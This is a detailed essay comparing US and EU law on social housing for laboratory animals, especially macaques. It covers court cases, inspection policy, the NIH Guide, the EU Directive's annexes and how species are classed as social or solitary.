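Suppose a laboratory keeps 40 female rhesus macaques in one room, each in her own cage. Under its plan, the monkeys can see and hear each other, some can touch through a mesh panel, and a staff member spends time with each one every day. An inspector cannot tell from the cages whether the laboratory is breaking the rule. She would have to read the plan, decide whether it matches accepted professional standards, ask what the veterinarian directed and check that staff follow the plan.

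A laboratory that keeps all its macaques in happy pairs but has never written a plan is breaking the rule, which requires laboratories to plan for the monkeys' social needs and follow that plan. The department expected most plans to include housing monkeys together, but the rule does not make this compulsory. In 1991 the department told commenters that its rules "do not specifically call for group housing".

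A plan that ignored company altogether would still fail, because the department wrote that housing primates alone without addressing their psychological and social needs would not comply. But it also described social interaction "with other nonhuman primates or humans" as part of well-being, which leaves room for a plan that relies partly on people. In its explanation, the department stressed that facilities had to meet social needs, however they did it, but the rule uses the weaker verb "address".

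The advantage of tying the duty to professional standards is that it becomes stricter without a new rule if veterinarians and primatologists come to agree that macaques should live in pairs. The disadvantage is that the people whose work the rule is supposed to control also have the most influence over what it requires.

Outsiders have difficulty checking these plans because the final rule lets a facility keep its plan in its own files until an inspector asks for it. An earlier version would have required facilities to submit their plans to the department, which could have allowed the public to request copies under freedom-of-information law.

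### Do plans count as minimum requirements?

The main legal challenge to the rule concerned exhibited animals. Marc Jurnove and the Animal Legal Defense Fund, a campaigning organisation of lawyers, sued the department. Jurnove objected to how a Long Island game farm kept its primates. In 1998 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided that he was entitled to sue, and in February 2000 it decided whether the rule was lawful.

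Jurnove argued that Congress had ordered minimum requirements and that the department had not set any. He thought a requirement had to specify how facilities may and may not house primates. Section 3.81 instead let facilities write their own plans, and he said any facility could find an obliging veterinarian and a fringe journal to support whatever it was already doing. He also argued that the department could not accept that companionship matters so much for well-being and then leave it out of the minimum requirements.

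A district court had agreed with him in 1996. It held that the department had let the businesses and laboratories it was supposed to regulate set the standards, because the department does not control their veterinarians. It also held that the department had a duty to require social housing. The court observed that the rule described when a facility might keep primates alone but contained no minimum requirement for keeping them together.

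The department replied that it had set requirements, five of which it counted as engineering standards: cage sizes, limits on restraint, enrichment, special attention for certain animals and the provision on social needs. It also argued that listing exceptions to social grouping made grouping the norm.

The D.C. Circuit sided with the department. Even Jurnove accepted that the rules on cage size were engineering standards, and the judges thought them central to what Congress wanted, since its members had written about adequate space. The judges wrote that the requirements "may be minimal but they are clearly mandatory", so they did not have to decide whether plans alone could ever satisfy an order to set minimum requirements. When they named the parts of the rule that were plainly engineering standards, they left out the provision on social needs and considered it separately.

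There the judges relied on the Chevron doctrine, named after the 1984 case that established it. Under that doctrine, judges accepted the responsible agency's reasonable interpretation of a law on questions Congress had not settled. Congress had not settled whether primates must live in groups. The comments gave the department conflicting evidence, and it was working "on the borders of the unknown", so the judges found its choice of a flexible rule reasonable.

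The decision establishes that cage sizes and limits on restraint are minimum requirements, and that the department could lawfully leave social life to the plans. It does not establish that a plan is itself a minimum requirement. The decision was probably correct under the law of the time, since Congress had written about a "physical environment" and its members had explained the phrase in terms of space and exercise.

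The court's reasoning is less convincing on whether the change of wording mattered in practice. In a footnote, the judges doubted that a requirement with exceptions would work much differently from the rule the department adopted, because the exceptions would have to be broad anyway. But the wording determines who has to justify their position when a monkey is housed alone. An inspector could have asked the laboratory for its reason under the 1989 draft, but has to find fault with the laboratory's plan under the 1991 rule.

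The 2019–20 survey gives each view some support. Caged rhesus macaques were no more likely to live socially in Britain or the EU, where social housing is the default, than in the United States. But among all primates kept indoors, a much smaller share lived socially in the United States than in Britain or the EU. This may be partly because the regions keep different mixes of species, so the survey doesn't show how much the law contributed.

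The Supreme Court abandoned the Chevron doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now interpret statutes for themselves, although the Court said the ruling did not overturn earlier decisions made under the old approach. If someone challenged the primate rule today, judges would defer less to the department, but the challenger would still face the 2000 decision and a statute that does not mention companionship.

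### The draft policy of 1999

The D.C. Circuit accepted that parts of the rule might be difficult to enforce, but noted that the department had begun to publish interpretations that would help. Its example was a 1999 draft policy meant to guide zoos, laboratories and other facilities on ensuring their primates' psychological well-being. The draft would have given inspectors something more definite to compare a plan with.

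The department then decided not to adopt the draft. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, the Animal Welfare Institute and three individuals challenged that decision in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Veneman*, which Leagle, a database of court rulings, lists under 2006. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the challenge could go ahead, but the court vacated the panel's opinion the following year. The case therefore left no binding ruling on the draft, and the draft never provided the help with enforcement that the D.C. Circuit had expected.

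### The petition and the 2023 ruling

In May 2014 the Animal Legal Defense Fund, the New England Anti-Vivisection Society (now Rise for Animals) and two other groups, one of them an alliance of primate sanctuaries, petitioned the department to write a new rule. According to the Fund's *Compelling the USDA to Protect Primates Used in Research*, they wanted standards for all laboratory primates similar to those that the NIH had adopted in 2013 for chimpanzees in research it funded. The NIH standards were much more specific than section 3.81. For example, they called for chimpanzees to live in complex social groups, ideally of at least seven animals.

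The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the branch of the department that enforces the Act, published the petition in May 2015 and asked for comments on "ethologically appropriate standards", meaning standards that fit the way a species naturally behaves (APHIS 2015). It later extended the deadline to the end of August. More than 10,000 comments arrived, and then nothing happened for years. In November 2019 the campaigners sued to force an answer. The department then refused the petition, and the campaigners sued again in July 2020 over the refusal.

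In March 2023, Judge Julie Rubin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland decided that second lawsuit, *New England Anti-Vivisection Society et al v. Goldentyer et al* (2023), and ruled that the refusal was unlawful. The winning side gave her two main reasons in the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Federal Judge Rules USDA Acted Unlawfully in Denying Petition* (2023). First, the department had defended the existing rule mainly by claiming that it inspected all the animals every year to check that facilities followed their plans. Its internal documents showed that this had not been true since 2019, so it had relied "on facts known by it to be false". Second, it had not responded to any of the 10,137 comments, many of them from scientists. *USDA Must Revisit Decision Over Research Primates' Care* (Lotshaw, 2023) reports that the judge wrote that the department's justification "approaches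 absurd".

Courts rarely overturn an agency's refusal to make a rule, so this was an unusual win. Judge Rubin sent the petition back to the department to reconsider, but she did not rule that monkeys must live together or that the 1991 rule was invalid. Caitlin Foley, a lawyer at the Animal Legal Defense Fund, told The Harvard Crimson that the department would have to adopt some of the requests or find another way to achieve the same aims. The department probably also had the legal option of refusing again, with accurate reasons and a reply to the comments.

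The government appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, and argued that Judge Rubin had misread the refusal letter. The Animal Law & Policy Clinic's *Clinic Fourth Circuit Response Brief Highlights USDA's False Statement* (2023) describes the December 2023 reply by the campaigners' lawyers, who argued that the government was trying to rewrite the letter's meaning after the fact. It is unclear how the appeal ended or whether the department has reconsidered the petition. The rule on social needs appears unchanged since 1991.

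### Who checks the plans

The dispute about inspections matters for social housing because the duty to plan would be only paperwork if inspectors didn't compare the plans with the animals' conditions. In 1991, commenters worried that nobody could enforce a rule based on plans. The department answered that an inspector would look at the animals and the facility, then read the plan and exemption records to verify what she had seen.

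Since February 2019, inspectors have normally made only part of the annual inspection at laboratories accredited by AAALAC, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Rise for Animals v. Gary Washington* (2025). AAALAC is a private nonprofit organisation whose members and funding come mostly from bodies that experiment on animals. Inspectors look at the animals, the facilities or the records, and rotate from one year to the next. An inspector may therefore see monkeys living alone one year and read the plan that explains why the year after, when some of the monkeys will have moved. She must carry out a full inspection if she finds enough problems, so the campaigners' description of the policy as a ban on full inspections is not quite accurate. But a monkey alone in a clean cage may not look like a problem to someone who has not read the plan.

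In 2018 the department asked the public whether it should rely on outside accreditation, and most respondents wanted it to keep full responsibility for inspections. It announced that it would not create new criteria for recognising outside programmes. Nine months later it started the partial inspections and told staff in an email that "there will be no stakeholder announcement". The campaigners learned of the policy from documents they obtained through a lawsuit.

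Rise for Animals and the Animal Legal Defense Fund challenged the policy itself in 2022. They claimed that accredited laboratories break the Act more often than others, which the courts did not test. Judge Rubin dismissed the case, and in July 2025 the Fourth Circuit agreed that the groups lacked standing, the right to bring a case. The groups had argued that partial inspections deprived them of information about violations. The court replied that the Act entitles the public to the department's reports but does not specify what the reports must contain. No court has yet ruled on whether partial inspections satisfy the Act's requirement to inspect every laboratory at least once a year.

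### The Guide

Laboratories with Public Health Service funding face stronger pressure to house monkeys together from the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, which they must follow to keep that funding. The Merck Veterinary Manual's *Regulatory Requirements Regarding Use of Laboratory Animals* dates the first version to 1963 and the current eighth edition to 2011.

The 2011 edition makes social housing the default for social species. A laboratory should justify single housing by the needs of an experiment or by a veterinary concern about the animal's welfare. Single housing should last no longer than necessary, and the animal should still have some contact with others where possible. A funded laboratory therefore needs a reason for each macaque it keeps alone, whatever its general plan contains. The *Guide* is close to the draft that the department abandoned in 1990, but it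 covers rats and mice as well as primates.

The passages on social housing in the National Academies' *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* use "should", which marks a strong recommendation and allows alternatives that a laboratory can justify, rather than "must", which would mark an obligation. Like section 3.81, the *Guide* relies on judgement, and its introduction describes performance standards as "essential" to applying it. The *Guide* applies to laboratories as a condition of their funding, and that condition doesn't cover a company that tests drugs on monkeys with its own money.

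The company may not be able to ignore the *Guide* entirely. Under section 3.81, its plan must follow accepted professional standards as cited in "reference guides", and the *Guide* is the best-known of these. The department took the cage heights in its 1991 rules from an earlier edition. On this reading, the 2011 edition raised the standard that every plan must meet. No court seems to have ruled on this argument, however, and a company could reply that its veterinarian directed something else.

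The effect on monkeys is hard to see in the figures. The share of American indoor primates living socially barely changed between 2014, three years after the eighth edition, and the 2019–20 survey. Laboratories may have paired the easy cases before 2014, and what the share would have been without the *Guide* is unknown. But if the default had been steadily changing practice over those years, the share should have risen more.

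A ninth edition of the *Guide* is planned, but it had not appeared by July 2026, so laboratories were still using the 2011 text. The National Academies, which publish the *Guide*, held listening sessions with 355 people who work in or around animal research, and then a public workshop in April 2024. The National Academies' *Update of the Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* still listed the committee that will write the new edition as "in formation" in July 2026, with AAALAC as one of its two sponsors. The committee will release its revisions in phases on a website, so the advice on social housing could change well before or after the rest.

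## The European rule that social animals live together

American law requires laboratories to plan for their primates' social needs, but only the *Guide* makes social housing the default. The European Union's Directive 2010/63/EU makes it the legal default, requiring laboratories to keep social animals together unless they have an exemption. The rule covers mice and rats as well as monkeys.

A directive binds the member states, which must each write its requirements into national law. Animal welfare was only one reason for a common housing standard. According to the preamble, differences between national rules were distorting the European Union's internal market, and some rules had fallen behind research on how housing affects animals and experimental results. The Directive contains many tables of cage sizes, possibly because laboratories and inspectors in 27 countries can compare measurements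 more easily than intentions. Countries could keep stricter rules as long as those rules did not obstruct trade.

### Article 33

Under the general duties in Article 33(1), laboratories must give every animal accommodation, an environment, food, water and care that suit its health and well-being. They must keep any restriction on its "physiological and ethological needs" to a minimum. For a macaque, ethological needs would include grooming and being groomed. Laboratories must also have the animals' conditions checked every day and end avoidable suffering as quickly as possible.

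On their own, these duties would be almost as open to interpretation as the American phrase "psychological well-being". Article 33(2) makes them more specific by requiring member states to apply the standards in Annex III, which has one part for all animals and another for particular species. The annex's cage sizes took effect in January 2017.

Article 33(3) lets member states grant exemptions from Annex III and from the duty to provide suitable accommodation, for scientific, animal-welfare or animal-health reasons. It does not allow exemptions from the duty to minimise restrictions. On a plain reading, a laboratory with permission to keep a monkey alone must still restrict her social life no more than necessary.

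### Stable groups of compatible individuals

Under section 3.3(a) of European Union Annex III, animals that are not naturally solitary "shall be socially housed in stable groups of compatible individuals". The American draft of 1989 required company "whenever possible", but the European rule has no such qualification, so a laboratory that tries to pair a macaque and fails still needs an exemption to keep her alone.

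A group can be as small as two. The smallest legal enclosure for macaques holds up to two adults, and the table for rabbits refers to "one or two socially harmonious animals". The general rule requires companions to be compatible, but they need not be of the same species.

The word "compatible" means that a laboratory cannot comply just by putting two animals in one cage. If one macaque wounds the other or keeps her from food, the laboratory is breaking the rule. But a laboratory can also use the word to justify keeping an animal alone, by calling her incompatible with others after one bad introduction. The annex limits this excuse for cats. A repeatedly aggressive cat may live alone only if the laboratory cannot find her a compatible companion, and staff must check cats who live together for social stress at least weekly. The annex has no similar wording for monkeys, although it allows macaques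 to live alone "only in exceptional circumstances".

Groups must also be "stable", so the same animals have to stay together over time. Without this requirement, a laboratory could give every macaque a compatible partner but change the partners every month to suit its experiments, and the monkeys would repeatedly have to settle who was dominant. The annex requires staff to watch carefully when animals join or rejoin a group, to avoid "disrupted social relationships". Under a footnote about rats, if the animals outgrow their space allowance towards the end of a long study, the laboratory must give priority to keeping the group stable.

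It is less clear whether the rule permits routine part-time pairing. Two macaques who share a cage only in the mornings always have the same partner, but they spend most of their lives alone. "Socially housed in stable groups" most naturally means that the animals live together, so part-time pairing should need an exemption. The matter is simpler for dogs, which may not be alone for more than four hours at a time. The limit for cats is 24 hours.

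There is no such limit for macaques, which is odd, since the preamble cites primates' "highly developed social skills" as a reason why using them raises special problems. Without a time limit, an inspector has to argue about what counts as exceptional instead of timing how long the animal has been alone, as she can with a dog.

Even so, the European rule is much easier to enforce than the American one. A laboratory that kept forty female macaques in forty separate cages might comply with American law if it had a good plan. An EU inspector who saw the cages would know at once that the laboratory needed exemptions, and could ask to see them.

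### From advice to law

The Directive's housing rule comes from the Council of Europe's *Guidelines for Accommodation and Care of Animals* (2006), the revised Appendix A of its convention on laboratory animals (ETS 123). The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has more members. The sentence in the guidelines is the same, except that social animals "should" live in stable groups, where the Directive has "shall".

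The convention requires the countries that have joined it to provide suitable housing, but its advice on company is not binding. Under Article 5, as published by Likumi.lv, a Latvian database of laws, animals in experiments must have housing appropriate to their health and well-being, while countries "should" pay regard to Appendix A, which contains the advice on company. In 2007 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, repeated the guidelines in a recommendation, which was not binding either. The Directive made company compulsory three years later.

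Much of Appendix A is still only advice:

| Subject | Binding under the Directive | Advice in Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| Companions for primates | compatible individuals | compatible members of the same species |
| Squirrel monkeys | alone only in exceptional circumstances | preferably groups of four or more |
| Young macaques | at least eight months with their mother | preferably 12 months |
| Rejoining a group | careful monitoring | specific methods for avoiding attacks |

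Rejoining a group is a common problem. If staff take a monkey out for a few hours to give her a drug, the others may attack her when she returns, because the social order may have changed. The Council of Europe suggests keeping her in a smaller enclosure attached to the group's, or separating all the monkeys briefly and returning them together. It also recommends visual barriers and several escape routes, so that a subordinate monkey can get away from a dominant one. These measures would help with the bad matches described above, but the Directive does not specifically require them.

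### Enclosures and infants

*Evaluating Behavioral Management Practices for Laboratory Nonhuman Primates* compares the legal minimum enclosure sizes in Europe and the United States. The European minimum is 3.6 cubic metres for an adult macaque, and the American minimum is 0.30 cubic metres for a monkey of up to 10 kg.

| Minimum for macaques | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| One adult | 3.6 m³ | 0.30 m³ |
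| Two adults together | 3.6 m³ | 0.60 m³ |
| Age at separation from the mother | 8 months | none |

The American figure for two adults is inferred from the allowance per animal, on the assumption that both weigh 10 kg or less. The European enclosure must also have at least two square metres of floor and be 1.8 metres high.

The second row matters more for social life than the twelvefold difference for a single monkey. A European laboratory must provide the same minimum space for one adult macaque as for two, so it saves no room by keeping them apart. An American laboratory that houses two macaques together must provide twice the minimum for one. The European rule therefore gives laboratories short of space a practical reason to pair their monkeys.

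It is hard to tell whether this incentive works. As noted above, caged rhesus macaques were no more likely to live socially in Europe than in the United States, but that comparison leaves out monkeys in indoor group pens, which are more common in Europe. Among facilities that answered the question, all of the British ones, 83% of those in the EU and 37% of the American ones used European-type pens. The survey also calls for more research on how enclosure size affects welfare, although studies of cage height have found benefits. A large enclosure makes it easier to house monkeys together, but a facility can still keep one alone in it.

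The rule on infants may prevent more harm than the rule on enclosures. In the EU, laboratories must leave young primates with their mothers for six to 12 months, depending on the species, and for at least eight months if they are macaques. American law sets no minimum age and requires only "special attention" for infants. Of the ten American facilities with nurseries that reported their youngest separation age in the survey, five took infants from their mothers at birth, two before six months and three at six months or later. The one EU facility that answered waited until nine months. The sample is small, but the European rule allows no exemption for early separation, the practice most strongly linked to self-injury in rhesus macaques.

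All ten American facilities also kept some nursery infants alone at times. Five said they delayed social housing as a matter of policy, for example while infants were in incubators or to discourage clinging. Some evidence supports discouraging clinging. Infants raised with an inanimate substitute mother and part-time contact with peers tend to develop more normal social behaviour than infants who live with peers continuously, perhaps because they cling to each other less.

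A European laboratory may take a macaque from her mother at eight months as long as it then houses her with other monkeys. Eight months is still early, since even Novak and Meyer's monkeys who later injured themselves were older than that, on average, when they left their social group. Housing her with other monkeys probably matters a great deal, but the studies described above did not test how much of the risk it removes.

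### Isolation as a harm to justify

The Directive also treats the loss of company as a harm that an experiment can cause. Annex VIII grades procedures as mild, moderate or severe by the pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm that an individual animal is likely to experience. Procedures under general anaesthetic from which the animal never wakes are graded "non-recovery". Housing restrictions that prevent natural behaviour count towards the grade.

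The annex gives examples of each grade, and two involve keeping social animals alone. The mild examples include ear biopsies, brain scans under sedation, and "short-term solitary caging of adult rats or mice of sociable strains". The severe examples include inescapable electric shocks and "complete isolation for prolonged periods of social species", such as dogs and primates.

The mild example covers only adults, which fits the evidence that rats separated at weaning develop problems that rats separated as adults generally do not. Raising young rats alone might therefore deserve a higher grade. The severe example covers only complete isolation, so it does not describe a macaque who lives alone in a room with other monkeys.

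None of the moderate examples involves separating an animal from others. By contrast, the annex grades confinement in a metabolic cage, a small cage for collecting urine and faeces, as mild for less than 24 hours, moderate for up to five days, and severe if the confinement severely restricts movement for a prolonged period. Someone grading an experiment that keeps a macaque alone for six months has to use the general definitions, under which long-lasting mild distress is moderate and long-lasting moderate distress is severe. Moderate seems the most defensible grade for an adult who can still see and hear others, given the depressive signs that some monkeys show within weeks. But the annex requires a judgement in each case, and a monkey's history of self-injury might justify a higher grade.

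The grade matters because an independent evaluation must weigh the likely harm to the animals against the expected benefits before a project can go ahead. A researcher who wants to isolate a monkey therefore has to justify the isolation as well as any surgery or drugs. The preamble also calls for a ban on procedures causing severe suffering that is likely to last and "cannot be ameliorated". Harlow's 12-month isolation of infants would be a strong candidate for this ban, although a researcher could point out that younger companions later repaired much of the damage in monkeys isolated for six months.

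This protection has a gap because Annex VIII grades only procedures. If a macaque lives alone between experiments because the laboratory has no partner for her, that time probably does not count as part of a procedure, so only the housing rule would protect her.

### The 2024 amendment

The Commission can update most of the Directive's annexes without a full new law, to keep up with science and technology. It did so in *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2024/1262* (2024), which added species-specific housing standards for starlings, house sparrows, great tits, blue tits, zebrafish and cephalopods. The Directive already covered these animals, but in 2010 there was not enough evidence to set detailed standards. Member states had until 4 December 2025 to adopt the changes and must apply them from 4 December 2026. Luxembourg chose to replace the whole annex in its national regulation, as its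 government's *Commentaires des articles* describes.

The new standards' rules on social housing vary by species. For starlings and sparrows, the tables set enclosure sizes for groups. Sparrows may live in larger groups in the same space if there are visual barriers, so the Commission accepted that being able to get out of sight partly makes up for having less space. For great and blue tits, the table includes an enclosure size for a single bird, and groups of more than ten need regular monitoring for aggression.

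These differences follow the advice of SCHEER, the Commission's scientific committee on health and environmental risks. In its *Opinion on the Revision of Annexes III and IV of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2023), SCHEER considered group housing necessary for starlings and sparrows, but thought single housing usually better for tits because they defend territories. It also recommended that tits always be able to hear others of their species, but the Commission did not include this in the new standards for tits.

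For cephalopods, laboratories must take account of each species' "group- or solitary-living habits", but the amendment does not classify species as group-living or solitary. Under the law, young squid and octopuses need conditions that limit how much they see of each other.

The rule for zebrafish, "Prolonged single housing shall be avoided," is the most puzzling. If zebrafish are not naturally solitary, the general rule already required laboratories to house them together. Laboratories could read the new sentence as a reminder of that requirement, or as permission to keep a fish alone for a short time without an exemption, which would make the specific rule weaker than the general one. The first reading seems better because the general rule remains in force, but a laboratory could reasonably argue for the second.

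The amendment changed nothing about primates, and the minimum enclosures for macaques are still those the Council of Europe approved in 2006. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), this was the only amendment of its kind since November 2018. Eurogroup for Animals wanted the Commission to go further (*More comprehensive update of annexes of animals in science Directive needed*, 2024). The process was slow partly because it involved national experts, SCHEER, and a consultation group that included scientists, industry, vets and animal welfare organisations.

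The Commission's power covers only the annexes, apart from Annex II (a list of primate species and dates) and the definitions of the severity grades and the criteria for assigning them. It does not extend to the article that defines which animals the Directive protects. So it seems the Commission could write housing standards for a newly studied fish, but could not use this power to bring emulated animals under the Directive. That would take new legislation.

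### The United Kingdom after Brexit

Britain's code of practice for housing laboratory animals contains both legally binding requirements and advice. An early draft, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the housing and care of animals*, was based on Appendix A of the Council of Europe convention, with additions from European expert groups and older British codes. For macaques, the final code sets the same binding minimums as the Directive, an enclosure of 3.6 cubic metres and eight months with the mother.

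The British code's advice is more demanding in places. Taking an infent from its mother early may count as a regulated procedure if it could cause suffering or lasting harm, and laboratories should then ask the Home Office whether they need a licence. The code also advises against stacking primate enclosures in tiers, a common practice in the United States, because monkeys flee upwards and need height to feel secure. Some British research funders set their own standards for primate housing as a condition of their grants, much as the Public Health Service does with the *Guide*.

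These rules stayed in place after Brexit, but later EU changes no longer apply automatically. The British government's online copy of the Directive leaves out amendments made after 31 December 2020. The 2024 standards are addressed to member states, so British laboratories do not have to follow them unless Britain adopts them. The 2019–20 survey took place while EU law still applied in Britain, so it cannot show whether leaving has made any difference.

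## Which animals count as social

Both laws protect an animal from living alone only if it counts as social, but they use different tests. The American primate rule requires laboratories to address the social needs of species "known to exist in social groups in nature". The European rule applies to every animal the Directive covers except those that are "naturally solitary". The two tests give the same result for rhesus macaques and rats, but they can give opposite results for a little-studied species. Both are hard to apply to animals that live together at some ages or seasons and apart at others.

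### The burden of not knowing

In the United States, APHIS's *Specifications for the Humane Handling, Care, Treatment, and Transportation of Nonhuman Primates* (1967) requires planning for the social needs of primates "known" to live in groups in the wild, so somebody must have observed them doing so. The text does not specify who must know this or how good the evidence has to be. If nobody has looked, the duty does not arise.

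European Union law instead presumes that animals are social, so a laboratory that wants to keep one alone needs either an argument that its species is solitary or an exemption. The law does not list solitary species or set a procedure for identifying them.

US and EU rules differ on animals whose social behaviour is unknown, such as some mouse lemurs, which are tiny nocturnal primates from Madagascar. Zoologists recognised two species of mouse lemur in the 1980s and now recognise about twenty, mostly because of genetic work. For some of these, little has been published beyond DNA, body measurements and capture sites. If a US laboratory kept six females of one such species in separate cages, its plan would not have to address their social needs, because nobody knows that the species lives in groups. An EU laboratory would have to house the six together or argue that they are naturally solitary,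 and it would have no evidence for that argument.

The American laboratory might find it harder to justify housing a less-studied mouse lemur alone. Female grey mouse lemurs, the best-studied species, often share sleeping holes with relatives, and a veterinarian could ask the laboratory to assume that other mouse lemurs do the same. The regulations also require laboratories to apply the minimum standards in line with accepted practice for each species. But whether to make that assumption would be the veterinarian's decision, and the social provision refers to what people know about the species.

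The European presumption in favour of company seems better, because its mistakes are easier to notice. If a laboratory houses solitary animals together by mistake, staff will often see wounds, or one animal guarding the food, within days. The law then obliges the laboratory to act, since it requires companions to be compatible. If a laboratory houses a social animal alone by mistake, staff may see nothing unusual. However, a subordinate animal can live in constant fear without being wounded, and some solitary animals fight so badly that the first night together is dangerous. The presumption therefore works only if staff introduce animals carefully and have spare cages.

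The department argued that primates differ too much for one rule, and the National Academies' *The Psychological Well-Being of Nonhuman Primates* (1998) echoed this. Those differences are a good reason to let plans vary, but not to treat a species as solitary until someone proves otherwise.

The two laws also treat solitary animals differently. The American rule that primates living alone must be able to see and hear others makes no exception for solitary species. When APHIS later copied this rule into its bird regulations, it limited it to "social species of birds". In Europe, the duty to maintain some contact applies only to animals housed alone under an exemption, which naturally solitary animals do not need. A solitary primate may therefore have neighbours it would prefer to avoid in an American laboratory but none in a European one.

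These differences matter less for the primates now in laboratories, most of which are macaques. *Evaluating Behavioral Management Practices for Laboratory Nonhuman Primates*, a 2019–20 survey, covered 50,842 animals, and close to nine in ten were macaques. The species that facilities named included no lorises, galagos, mouse lemurs or orang-utans. The only nocturnal primates were 509 owl monkeys, which are not solitary because they live in the wild as pairs with their young. Hard cases are more common among rodents, rabbits, fish and cephalopods, which only the European rule covers in full.

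### Living alone, foraging alone and tolerating company

People call an animal solitary for at least three reasons: it lives and sleeps alone, it looks for food alone, or it fights when caged with another. An animal often fits some of these descriptions but not others, as the table shows. The table describes typical adults, and every row has exceptions.

| Animal | Lives alone in the wild | Forages alone | Shares an enclosure in captivity |
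|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian hamster | yes | yes | often fights |
| Orang-utan | mostly, except mothers with young | mostly | usually tolerates others |
| Grey mouse lemur | females often share sleeping sites | yes | usually, with trouble between males in the breeding season |
| Owl monkey | no, lives in pairs with young | no | yes, with a mate and young |
| Male mouse | no, shares a territory with females and young | often | brothers often, strangers rarely |
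| Male rabbit | no, lives in a group with a warren | grazes near others | rarely, after puberty |
| Octopus | yes, in most species | yes | depends on species, size and space |

The Syrian hamster, the common laboratory hamster, is a clear example of a solitary mammal. *Notes on the current distribution and the ecology of wild golden hamsters* (Gattermann et al., 2001) reports that no inhabited burrow surveyed in northern Syria and southern Turkey held more than one adult. In laboratories, young littermates can usually live together, but adults often fight, and females commonly attack males unless the females are ready to mate.

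The European table for hamsters sets a minimum enclosure of 800 square centimetres and requires 250 square centimetres for each animal over 100 grams, so three adults may share the smallest legal cage. The table does not distinguish between hamster species, although some are more sociable than others. A laboratory could read it as permission to keep Syrian hamsters in threes, or treat them as naturally solitary and ignore the allowance per animal. The field evidence fits the second reading much better, but a laboratory has to supply that evidence itself.

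Orang-utans are solitary in a weaker sense. Adult males with fully grown cheek pads spend most of their time alone and avoid each other. Females usually travel only with their young, who stay with them for seven years or more. But orang-utans know their neighbours, gather in trees full of ripe fruit, and are more sociable in Sumatra than in Borneo, probably because Sumatra has more food. Many zoos keep them in groups without much fighting. Many orang-utans therefore seem to live apart because a forest cannot feed several large apes in one place, which is not a problem in zoos, where keepers provide the food.

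It is unclear whether this counts as "known to exist in social groups in nature", because the answer depends on what counts as a group. The American rule's special provisions for great apes do not mention companionship. In Europe the question rarely arises in laboratories, because the Directive bans experiments on great apes except under an emergency clause.

Nocturnal primates that forage alone are easy to misclassify as solitary, because observers at night see one animal at a time. A female grey mouse lemur hunts insects alone at night but may spend the day curled up with her sister. A laboratory that relied on the night-time observations would house her alone and deprive her of that company. Foraging alone is therefore weak evidence that an animal is solitary. Sleeping alone is stronger evidence, especially where there is plenty of room to share.

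Most octopuses live alone, and larger ones sometimes eat smaller ones, but there are well-documented exceptions. Gloomy octopuses gather at two sites in Jervis Bay, Australia, where they signal to each other, fight and evict each other from dens. In the larger Pacific striped octopus, a male and a female may share a den for days while mating.

The European Commission's 2024 amendment does not classify octopuses as solitary or group-living. Its table sets one standard for the whole octopus family, including the space to add for each extra animal "in group-holding". The largest octopuses need at least 4,000 square centimetres of water surface for the first animal and 1,200 for each further one. Laboratories therefore have a reason to group octopuses that may attack each other, because it saves a lot of space, although grouping incompatible animals would break the general rule.

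### Male mice and male rabbits

House mice and rabbits are social species by any reasonable test, but keeping adult males together is often difficult. A dominant male mouse typically defends a territory that contains several females and their young, and drives other adult males away. A cage of unrelated adult males therefore has no equivalent in the wild, where young males can leave the territory.

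Kappel, Hawkins and Mendl (2017) reviewed the research on fighting among male mice housed together in *To Group or Not to Group?* Males that have lived together since before puberty, usually as littermates, get along better than males that meet as adults. When staff clean the cage, moving nest material to the clean one tends to reduce fighting, while moving urine-soaked bedding tends to increase it. Strain also makes a big difference. Males of the inbred SJL strain are notorious for killing their cage mates, while males of the common C57BL/6 strain are usually calmer.

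It is unclear how much male mice suffer from living alone. In preference tests, males chose to spend time near another male rather than alone, which suggests that they want some kind of company. But most of these tests used males that could get away from each other, so the results provide little evidence about sharing a small cage with an aggressive male. For males of an aggressive strain, living alone may well be less harmful than sharing a cage.

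Wild rabbits live in groups that share a warren. Males compete for rank, mostly during the breeding season, and a losing male can run away. Laboratory males begin seriously injuring each other at about three or four months of age, so laboratories usually house them alone unless they have been castrated. The European table for rabbits over 10 weeks old does not mention sex. An unneutered male rabbit therefore belongs to a social species and falls under the duty to house animals together, but often cannot safely share a cage with another male. A neutered male or a spayed female might be a suitable companion, so he may be incompatible with most of the laboratory's rabbits without being solitary.

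A single label for a whole species does not fit such cases. If the European Commission declared mice naturally solitary because the males fight, millions of females would lose their right to company. Housing every mouse with others because the species is labelled "social" would lead to the deaths of some males. The European rule works for both sexes because it requires "compatible individuals" and lets laboratories seek an exemption for males with no compatible partner.

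### Social floors for particular animals

Instead of using a general test, some rules set the minimum company that one kind of animal must have. The most demanding was the NIH's 2013 standard for research chimpanzees, which called for groups of ideally at least seven, though people often describe seven as a strict requirement. The advisory panel that drafted the standard also wanted each group to have several males and several females.

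The standard was still far stricter than anything else in American practice. The advisers considered pairs, trios and groups of four to six too simple for chimpanzees' social needs, and wanted a veterinarian and a primatologist to review any group smaller than the standard that lasted longer than necessary. The European Union, by contrast, considers a compatible partner enough for macaques.

The minimum of seven is based on how chimpanzees live. In the wild they belong to communities of dozens, split into small parties that change through the day, and form alliances, none of which a pair can reproduce. But no experiment has shown that welfare rises sharply at seven, so the figure is an expert judgement about how many animals it takes to give each a choice of companions. The NIH stopped supporting invasive research on chimpanzees in 2015, so the standard now has little practical effect in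 laboratories. It remains the best American example of a minimum standard that covers the complexity of an animal's social life as well as whether it has company.

The minimum requirement for marine mammals is simpler. The eCFR's *Separation* (2001), the government's online text of the rule, requires animals "known to be primarily social in the wild" to live with at least one compatible animal of the same or a biologically related species. This covers dolphins but not polar bears, which live mostly alone. The veterinarian can make an exception after consulting the staff who look after and train the animal. Any animal kept apart must have a written plan that justifies the length of the separation and provides for regular review.

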